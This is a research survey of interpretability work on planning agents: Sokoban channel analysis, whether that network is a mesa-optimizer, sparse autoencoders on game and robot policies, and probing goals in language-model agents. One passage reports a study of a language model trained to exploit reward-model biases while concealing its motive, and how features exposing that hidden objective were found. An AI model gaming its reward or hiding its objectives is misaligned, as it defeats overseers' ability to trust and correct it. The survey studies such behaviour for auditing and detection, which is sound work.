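The explanation is plausible, but Taufeeque and colleagues infer it from the lower scores. A direct test would be to remove the probe's weights on all channels outside the path groups and repeat the edits. If the success rate rose to that of the channel edits, that would show that the correlated channels caused the lower scores. Another possible cause is the shift between channels and board. The probes read all channels at the same position, so in a shifted channel they read the value for a neighbouring square. Someone who edits channels one at a time can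 correct each shift.

### How the network builds a plan

Once researchers have identified the channels that hold the plan, they can study the weights between those channels to see how the network constructs it. This is harder with a probe, because its direction mixes many channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found four main steps in the construction.

Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent first activate the path channels at or near those objects. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At the start, the box-right channel might be active only at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target.

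The next step extends these fragments. If the agent pushes a box right from square 1, the box arrives at square 2, where the agent can push it right again. One set of weights therefore copies activation in the box-right channel one square to the right. Another copies it one square to the left, so the plan also grows backwards from the target. After one extension, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after two, the fragments meet at square 3. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels. Other weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the path turn. These are weaker, so the plan tends to continue straight where it can.

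These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they amount to part of a model of the game. Bush and colleagues had already suspected, from the plans they decoded, that the network searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the kernels show how it does so.

The network stops extending a path by adding negative activation at targets and obstacles, which cancels the spillover from the kernels. The same kernels can also carry a negative value back along a path and erase the path. In one level, the network extended a path backwards from the target. The path went straight through a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back and weakened the path at the junction, and a different branch grew and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

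Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded just after the value at a neighbouring square became negative. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling which of two paths to take.

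That choice is the last step. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a level with two equally good paths, where the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both paths appear in the activations, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box's square. Within the first few steps, the down channel becomes more active than the right one, and the right-first path disappears. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both paths stay active.

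A small calculation shows how a slight lead can decide the matter. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves is about 0.5, and the average weight to those of another direction is about −0.2. Ignoring the gates and the fresh input from the board, the activations *d* (down) and *r* (right) at the box's square then change like this:

$$d'=0.5\,d-0.2\,r,\qquad r'=0.5\,r-0.2\,d$$

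Each update multiplies the sum of *d* and *r* by 0.3 and their difference by 0.7, so the difference more than doubles relative to the sum. If *d* starts at 0.52 and *r* at 0.48, the difference is 4% of the sum. After four updates it is larger than the sum, so *r* is negative. In the real network, input from the board and from neighbouring squares keeps the winning path from fading. The lead comes from a bias in the weights, which makes the down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the right channels do.

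The network still has to turn the winning box plan into a move. An agent-down channel copies the box-down channel one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other agent channels compute the agent's path to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole grid, where the output layers read it.

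Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the plan faded before its two ends could meet. The original network could solve a simple zigzag level only up to 15×15. Multiplying the weights that write new values into the memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25×25, but larger factors made the plans unstable. The repair also depended on a probe. The output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the researchers had to replace them with a small probe for the next action.

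### Why channels do well in this network

The DRC is close to an ideal case for finding plans in individual channels. Its gates favour features that line up with channels, and its layers have the same layout as the board. The plan also involves only 16 combinations of movement direction (four), mover (agent or box) and time (near or far future). The network has 96 channels, so there is little pressure to represent several features in overlapping directions in activation space.

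The network uses between three and six channels, rather than one, to represent each direction of box movement. One reason is that it needs both long-term and short-term storage for the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues also point to speed. A 3×3 filter can move information by only one square at a time, so repeating a channel in several layers lets the plan grow by several squares within a single step. The 29 combined channels are even further from having one channel per variable. One of them represents future downward pushes of boxes together with the agent's steps in the other three directions. It is polysemantic by the usual standard, although all its meanings relate to the plan.

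The successful edits also worked on groups of channels, so they support treating a small labelled set of channels, rather than a single channel, as the unit of analysis. Labelling 96 channels by eye is feasible but involves judgement. Taufeeque and colleagues later tried an automatic method that labels a channel when it predicts a certain kind of move well enough. Its labels for box and agent channels agreed fairly well with the manual ones (F1 of 73.7%). It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of four more networks trained the same way from different random starting weights. The extension kernels also appeared in all four. The finding therefore holds across several training runs, though all five networks share an architecture and a game.

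The 21 unlabelled channels are among the 37 whose combined ablation cut the solve rate by only 10.5%, so they can't hold much information about the plan that the network couldn't reconstruct. They may still carry some, since adding future moves to the regression described above raised the average correlation for these channels from 0.16 to 0.40. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes leads it to a different plan.

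Researchers can use probes before they know how a network is organised, an advantage that the comparison of edits does not show. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network without memory, to play Sokoban. A probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 84.5% on it, about as good as on the DRC. The search for path channels covered only the DRC, and it came after the probe studies had established that the network represents the directions of future moves square by square.

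### Is this a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. Such networks matter for safety because this objective could differ from the one the developers trained for. *Pacing Outside the Box* already called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, mainly because of its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues now say their analysis establishes that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, citing the network's planning process and what they describe as a learned value function.

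There is good evidence that the network searches. It builds alternative paths, removes those that hit obstacles and chooses among the rest. The 2024 study failed to find several plans represented at the same time. Its probe gave only one answer per square and was trained on labels that recorded only what the agent eventually did, so it was poorly suited to showing a path that the network would later reject. The channels show both of the equally good paths at once.

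The case for a value function is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given state. Positive activation spreads from targets and negative activation from obstacles, and the network takes the path with the stronger activation. But a Q-function for this game should also reflect the penalty for each step, and their own experiment shows that the activations do not. In a level with two paths from the same box to a target, one of length 13 and one of length 7, they wrote both paths into the network's starting state so that each stopped two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, although its six extra steps would lose it 0.6 points. When the longer path stopped three squares short and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter path.

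So the choice depends on which path connects first, and how strongly, not on the path's total length. In normal play the network usually picks the shorter path, because it extends paths at a fixed speed and finishes short ones sooner. The experiment gave the long path a head start it would not normally have, so it doesn't show that the agent tends to waste steps. It does show that the preference for short paths comes from how the search runs rather than from a stored estimate of their value.

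A mechanism of this kind can still count as search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all routes outwards at the same pace, also finds the shortest route without comparing lengths. Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how much one requires of the internal objective. The network qualifies if reliably selecting paths that connect boxes to targets is enough. A stricter definition would require it to represent how good each plan is and choose on that basis, and the evidence does not establish that it does.

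The network has a separate value output, which Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues predicted from the activations of the whole board with an R² of at least 97.7%. They suspect that the network computes it by counting the squares on the agent's planned path. When they probed individual squares for value, they found no sign of separate values for competing plans. As in the Leela chess network, an accurate value output is not evidence that the policy chooses its moves by value.

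Some assessment of the whole plan would also have helped in some levels. In one, the agent tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. Each push makes sense as part of a path from a box to a target, but the two paths can't both succeed. Competition between directions at a single square would not necessarily detect this conflict. The failure is not general, since this is only one level and Bush and colleagues saw their network reassign boxes to different targets in others.

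In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their finding "sort of a value function", which fits the evidence better than the paper's wording. The slides still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. An earlier post from the same line of research, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, was more cautious about a simpler network, calling it technically a learned optimizer but of limited use for studying more capable ones because it could pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network may have a similar limitation. One could test how flexible its objective is by writing a false target into the entity channels at an empty square. If new paths grew towards that square and the agent delivered a box there, that would show the search can at least take a new destination, as the maze network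 did when researchers edited its cheese channels.

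## Learning features without naming them first: sparse autoencoders on policies

Researchers could inspect the Sokoban network's channels by eye because there were only 96 and most represented part of the plan. Larger policies have far more activations, and superposition may keep their features from lining up with single neurons. A probe can find a feature along any direction in activation space, but only if the researcher already thought to look for it. A probe trained on push directions won't reveal that the network also represents whether the agent is stuck.

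A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue for this order in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A linear probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about what a network represents, but they expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable.

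### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a layer's activations *x* and computes *m* feature activations *f*, where *m* is usually larger than the number of neurons. It then rebuilds *x* from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i\,d_i$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The vector *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the feature is on. Training minimises

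$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the activations *f<sub>i</sub>*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of each *d<sub>i</sub>* at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the activations sparser.

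In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a good dictionary would contain the three vectors of the triangle. It would describe the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as feature 2 at full strength, whereas the neurons show only two partial activations.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the penalty also weakens features that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. The top-k variant avoids this by keeping the *k* largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, which lets some inputs use more features than others. In either variant, some features, called dead features, may never activate on any input. Researchers often add a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live features miss.

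Training an SAE requires choosing a layer, a dictionary size and a level of sparsity. A badly chosen layer can still produce features that look meaningful. The warning sign is that editing them does nothing, because the network has already copied the information elsewhere. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in the language model Gemma 2 2B, which was prompted to give the first letter of a word. After layer 17, the information about the letter had moved to the last token of the prompt, so edits at the word itself had little effect.

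If the dictionary is too small, it reconstructs some inputs much worse than others. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small. Only the larger one had a feature for the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589 and the larger one's by 0.293. If the dictionary is too large, many of its features may be dead, or it may split a single feature of a smaller dictionary into several.

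Sparsity affects when features fire. Chanin and colleagues found that if an SAE allows too few active features per input, each feature is precise but misses many cases. If it allows too many, features also fire on unrelated inputs. The cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active features per input in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, though results varied by letter.

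### Game-playing agents

DuPlessie trained SAEs on deep Q networks, which output a Q-function. The SAEs worked well and found a number of interpretable features, but many other features were dead. SAEs trained on the most effective networks tended to have a consistent number of dead features, so DuPlessie suggests that the number of live features may reflect how many the task requires.

A count of features doesn't show whether any of them represents a target or a plan. Even a feature that tracked value would be unsurprising, because a Q network must compute values to produce its output.

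*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the features of a small transformer in more detail. The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which it clears a board of nine objects by putting each into one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape, and no shape has the same bucket under both rules. Circles, for example, belong in bucket 0 under one rule and in bucket 1 under the other. The agent has to guess the rule on its first move and can switch to the other rule if the game rejects that move.

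For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time they were active. Together, these features covered 78.5% of the relevant decisions for shapes and 100% for buckets. The groups were less reliable than their individual features because each feature adds its own false positives. When at least one feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average.

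One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1, a guess that succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly sent a square to bucket 2. These features represent the agent's current move combined with the stage of the episode. They are not evidence that the agent plans later moves or values clearing the board.

Tan and colleagues also trained their SAE to predict the agent's action scores from the features, which favours features that help predict its actions. They did not edit any features, so it is unknown whether the agent uses them.

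### Robot policies

Much of the newer work studies vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Most of the experiments below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared three ordinary policies of this kind with four that also learn to predict how the scene will change. It classed features as memorised if they were specific to particular episodes or objects, reactive if they described the current situation, and predictive if they carried information about later states or actions. At most 1.2% of the live features in the ordinary policies were predictive. In LingBot-VA, which predicts the future scene before choosing its actions, 53.2% were predictive in the part of the network that represents the predicted scene.

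Predictive features come closer to a plan than anything in the rule-learning agent. But LingBot-VA is designed to generate a future scene, so part of it must contain information about the future. Forecasting a scene is also different from choosing a sequence of moves. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, since they labelled most features with a classifier and did not test them by intervention.

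Their counts also make it doubtful that DuPlessie's idea extends across architectures. The policies π<sub>0.5</sub> and X-VLA succeeded about equally often on LIBERO (96.6% and 95.8%). Yet of the roughly 2,000 features in each SAE for their action activations, 242 were live for π<sub>0.5</sub> and 529 for X-VLA.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for features that distinguish success from failure. They recorded 500 attempts by the policy OpenVLA, of which 51.6% succeeded, and trained an SAE with 2,048 features. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. This feature was highly active when the gripper stayed almost still near the object it was supposed to move. Feature 1578 was most active when the robot was carrying an object towards the basket, and 28 of its top 30 attempts succeeded.

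Feature 480 predicts failure, but it may represent being stuck, which usually comes before a failure, rather than low value. Rogers and colleagues didn't edit the features to find out what they do. The SAE features were hardly better predictors than the raw activations, with an AUROC (the probability that a predictor ranks a failure above a success) of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the activations. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports features selectively active in one type of failure, which it calls state hallucination.

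*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) both named features and intervened on them. The researchers chose names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired in new episodes. No neuron in OpenVLA met this threshold. To intervene, they held one feature at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Intervening along random directions instead had little effect.

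This is good evidence that SAE features can be better units than neurons in a robot policy. But the features that passed the test represent the next movement, such as moving the arm down. The list of concepts didn't include which object the robot was supposed to fetch or how good an outcome would be, so the study couldn't have found features for a target or a value.

The SAE's input also matters. In earlier work, Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector and found that at most one feature in ten was general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this low share to the averaging, and they found many general features after training on each token separately.

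Features that seem specific to one task may also matter for others. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) selected features linked to particular events in a task and zeroed them. In both OpenVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub>, this lowered success on other tasks by nearly as much as on that task. Many of these features are probably involved in general skills such as grasping.

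### Replacing the target in an instruction

The clearest result about a target comes from *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026), which studies a version of π<sub>0.5</sub> trained on LIBERO. In two of its scenes, the robot had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The instruction named either the bowl on the stove or the one on the wooden cabinet. The experiment left the text unchanged and edited the activations at the location words.

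They first had to check that the robot used the instruction at all. Without any instruction, the policy succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across the ten tasks of this type, so they used only scenes where it succeeded at most three times in ten without an instruction.

To replace "stove" with "cabinet", they selected the features most specific to each word. They set the "stove" features to zero and the "cabinet" features to their usual values, which changed the feature activations from *z* to *z′*. The edited activations were

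$$x'=x+\mathrm{Dec}(z')-\mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

where Dec is the decoder. Adding only the difference preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The table shows how often the robot then fetched the other bowl. For comparison, the last row gives the results of patching the word's whole activation vector.

| Edit | Stove to cabinet | Cabinet to stove |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, 16 features per word | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
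| Layer 0, up to 64 features per word | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Layer 5, 16 features per word | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Layer 5, up to 64 features per word | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Patching at layer 0 or 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Random features almost never redirected the robot in these tests, so the successes aren't due to general disruption. But the best number of features at layer 0 differed between the two scenes. Patching worked every time, and a fixed steering vector (the average difference between the two words' activations) succeeded in 8 to 10 out of 10 attempts at twice its natural strength.

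Removing single features had little effect. Perales Valdes and Garg removed 40 features one at a time, 32 of them chosen for their link to a goal word, and in 39 cases the robot still succeeded at least 80% of the time. The edits of 16 features per word also affected many other features. When the researchers ran the edited activations through the SAE again, a median of 397 other features had switched on or off at layer 0, compared with 124 when they changed the word in the instruction itself.

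These edits change which object the robot fetches, so the features do represent a target. But the instruction supplies that target, and layer 0 is only one block after the input, so an edit there is close to rewriting the word in the instruction. The layer 5 results are better evidence about the network's own processing, but they were weaker. In four other scenes, where the instructions named different objects, the edits at layer 5 succeeded at most 4 times in 20.

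Patching the activations for the goal word alone worked up to layer 6 for locations and layer 2 for objects. Patching those for the camera images as well worked up to layer 13 for both. The policy apparently combines the instruction with the image early on, after which the word itself no longer controls the robot. These experiments did not identify a planned route or a stored value for reaching the target.

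### A planned rhyme and a hidden objective

Language models provide better feature-level evidence of a plan. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles the transcoders used on the chess network but covers all the model's MLP blocks with one set of 30 million features. When they gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

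Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line that ended naturally in "habit". Injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 random poems led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the "rabbit" poem, steering affected the final word only when applied at the line break, which fits the idea that the model plans there.

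The features represent a future word, and changing them alters both that word and the words that lead up to it. This is stronger evidence of a plan than the Leela experiments provide, because the researchers there did not insert a different future move. Still, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

Later work suggests that such planning is far from universal. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but in activation patching tests, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the information at that position. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* describes features for a planned word such as "accountant" that lead the model to write "an" instead of "a". Ablating them changed the output, but even large models seldom planned far ahead when writing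 couplets. *What's the plan?* reports that simpler steering methods can also change planned rhymes in many models, so learned features aren't necessary for this kind of edit.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence of a represented objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on fictional documents describing biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also began to exploit other biases from the documents without being trained to, and it learned to conceal its motive.

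Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represents the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 test prompts written as a dialogue between a human and an assistant, whatever the topic, but in only one without the dialogue format. One of the untrained biases was a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

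This goes beyond representing a location or a planned word, because the features concern what earns a high score and influence several unrelated behaviours.

The bias features, however, are only part of the objective. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, they played only a small part. Most of the effect came from general recipe features, which training had apparently tied directly to chocolate. The researchers also knew the objective before they searched, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary would reveal an unknown one.

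### Are the features natural units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small and concluded that SAEs do not find a canonical set.

The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated features already there, and the researchers had to swap them for those features instead of adding them.

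Their second method trains another SAE on the feature directions of the first. The feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it shows that many features share parts.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a network represents blue and square along two perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with separate features needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct a blue square, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature along the sum of the two directions gives the same result with an activation of 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six properties, while a larger one could reduce the penalty by learning all nine combinations. If the agents that Brown and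 Young trained on coloured shapes stored colour and shape this way, a large dictionary might contain a feature for red crosses even though the network represented red and cross separately.

Features can also split as the dictionary grows. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless, since a researcher can easily identify both features and combine them.

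Absorption is more troublesome. It occurs when one feature implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". The SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". The "short" feature carried the missing information, and most of that feature's effect on the model's answer disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

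Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. An SAE trained on a policy could have the same problem. If it had a general feature for "this object is the target" and a specific one for "the mug is the target", the general feature might stay off whenever the target was a mug. Someone who monitored only the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the robot had no target.

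SAEs designed to reduce splitting don't necessarily help with steering. Perales Valdes and Garg tried Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. These split words less often, but in the scenes with different objects, editing features selected for the goal word worked about as well as random edits. Simple methods are also hard to beat at detection. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task, no SAE feature did as well as a linear probe.

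### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than abandoning SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) takes a similarly practical approach to language models. It compares feature activations on examples with and without a desired property, then adds the direction of the most distinctive feature. This requires only a direction that works, even if another dictionary would have supplied a different one.

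The results also depend less on chance than the dispute over canonical units might suggest. Ahmed and colleagues trained two dictionaries on OpenVLA from different random starting points, and 81 to 83% of the named features appeared in both. The comparison covers only dictionaries of the same size and features that had already passed a strict test, so agreement may be lower for other features.

Comparisons with simple baselines also leave out the main reason to use an SAE, which is that its dictionary can suggest features the researcher didn't expect, such as the bias feature that was active in every dialogue. A probe needs labels, and the steering vector for π<sub>0.5</sub> needed two instructions that differed in the target, so both methods work only if the researcher already knows what to look for.

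But the policy studies have so far made little use of this advantage. Ahmed and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance, Tan and colleagues looked for known shapes and buckets, and Perales Valdes and Garg started from the words of the instruction. Rogers and colleagues came closest to open-ended discovery, because they selected features by outcome before describing the behaviour that went with them.

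Some edits may disappoint because of how researchers select features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the correlation between a feature and a behaviour generally doesn't determine the effect of editing the feature. They ablated single features in four pairs of models and SAEs. Where the ablation had an effect, an estimate based on the gradient of the output predicted its direction in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17 to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

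Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar reversal in π<sub>0.5</sub>. One feature reliably fired when the arm was about to move in the positive *x* direction. Holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. Directions from supervised probes also pointed the wrong way, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. Researchers who want to redirect a policy should therefore choose features by their estimated effect on its actions, and check the sign of that effect before relying on a feature's name.

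## When a goal can be read but not edited

A probe can predict an agent's goal well even when changing the activations it reads does not redirect the agent. This was only partly true of the Sokoban probe for the agent's own movements, since edits along it worked about a fifth of the time. In a language model that navigates grids, all 456 attempts to change a move by patching a single layer failed.

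### A map decoded from a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as text, with one token per cell, and chooses one of four moves at each step to reach a goal square. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open floor to dense mazes.

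The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model begins to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of one cell to label that cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (the filler around small grids). Applying the probe to every cell produces a map. A nonlinear probe, an MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons, labelled around 70% of cells correctly and reached 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe averaged 39.1%.

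The map is roughly right about where the agent and the goal are. The nonlinear probe correctly labelled the goal's cell 83 to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. The average location error was below two steps for both the agent and the goal at every grid size, except for the goal at 15×15, where it was 2.3. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

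Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. On average, 57.9% were, with 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some of the model's mistakes will be optimal on a map with a slightly misplaced goal, whether or not the model uses that map. One could estimate how many by moving the agent and the goal similar distances in random directions and counting the mistakes that are optimal on those maps.

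The moves also fit the real grid better. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues point out that they had to reduce each blurred location to a single cell, which may explain the lower figure. But the same gap would appear if the model mostly looked up the grid in its prompt and made little use of the summary that the probe reads.

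A second target can also cause mistakes that even a perfect map would not prevent. In grids with a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it.

After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. A separate decoder, trained to predict the next ten moves, predicted the first move more accurately than before (53.9%, up from 40.3%). But the model's next move is practically fixed by then, so a decoder that gets it right only about half the time is missing much of the information about it. A smaller decoder reached 66.5%. Similarly, the layout may still be available to the model at other tokens.

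### Why the linear probe had to fail

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. The linear probe, however, could not have drawn a good map from any code. It receives the activations *a* and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) side by side, so its score for "goal" is a sum of separate terms:

$$s_{\text{goal}}(a,x,y)=w\cdot a+u\,x+v\,y+b$$

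The term *w*·*a* is the same for every cell of a grid, so it raises or lowers all the scores equally. The highest-scoring cell depends only on *u* and *v*, which are fixed after training. The probe therefore gives the highest score to the same corner wherever the goal is.

The final label also depends on the scores of the other four classes, so the probabilities are slightly less constrained than the score. But the boundary between any two labels is still a straight line with a fixed slope, which the activations can only shift. Such a probe can't represent scattered walls, and it could enclose a moving goal only by mislabelling much of the rest of the grid.

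Suppose the model did use a linear code, and that two of its activations were simply the goal's column *g* and row *h*. One score that is highest at the goal is

$$2gx+2hy-x^2-y^2$$

With the goal at (2, 3), the cell (2, 3) scores 13 and each of its four neighbours scores 12. Computing this score requires multiplying activations by coordinates, which the sum above can't do. A linear probe with separate weights for each cell can compute it, because *x* and *y* are then constants. A bilinear probe like the one for chess moves can too. The probe that Arghal and colleagues used would fail on this code, even though the code is perfectly linear.

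Their appendix contains a fairer comparison, using a task that both linear and nonlinear probes could do. They trained both kinds to predict the number of steps to the goal from the activations alone, and the two did about equally well. The nonlinear probe had the smaller average error, 3.16 steps against 3.40 before reasoning and 2.67 against 3.13 afterwards. But the linear probe explained slightly more of the variance before reasoning (an R² of 0.42 against 0.40) and clearly more afterwards (0.47 against 0.36).

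The result concerns distance rather than location, and both probes could partly predict distance from the size of the grid. It therefore doesn't show that the model encodes its map linearly, but the 39.1% isn't evidence against that either. Arghal and colleagues cite a precedent for linear encoding in a model trained on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the model represents the board, and Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe can decode it. Since Arghal and colleagues have published their activations, anyone could train a linear probe with separate weights for each cell.

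### Patching one layer at a time

To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept pairs in which the two grids shared no optimal move and the model chose an optimal move in both. They then copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, using all the grid's tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning or those just after it. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

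Patching all layers at once always changed the move. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply break the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers.

Replacing every layer at the grid's own tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, so the success of this edit shows little more than that the model's output depends on its prompt.

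The failures also suggest that the information is spread over tokens as well as layers. A transformer computes everything above a layer from that layer's activations, so patching every token at layer 15 would make the model predict the same next token as it does for the other grid. When patching only some tokens changes nothing, the others must still carry enough of the original information to determine the move. Just after the reasoning, for instance, the model can still attend to the reasoning text, which probably names the move. If the model writes more text after a patch, the new tokens can also attend to the original grid through the layers below the patch.

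Some of the 456 patches may also have had effects that the researchers missed, because they recorded only whether the chosen move changed. After reasoning, the probability of that move is close to 1, so a patch could lower its log odds considerably without changing the choice. Measuring log odds, as in the chess experiments, would reveal this.

### An agent whose goals were easier to change in its weights

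The post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a different kind of failure. Its agent, a transformer with about five million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for achievements, many of which have prerequisites. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The study used linear probes to look for these intermediate steps, called instrumental goals. The probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with.

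These probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because what the agent sees and carries often makes it obvious what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals, and the post concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When the raw observation already predicts the next goal well, the activations can't predict it much better, whether or not they represent that goal. A better test would use situations that look the same but lead to different goals, for example because of something the agent saw earlier. Such situations probably exist, since the agent has access to past observations.

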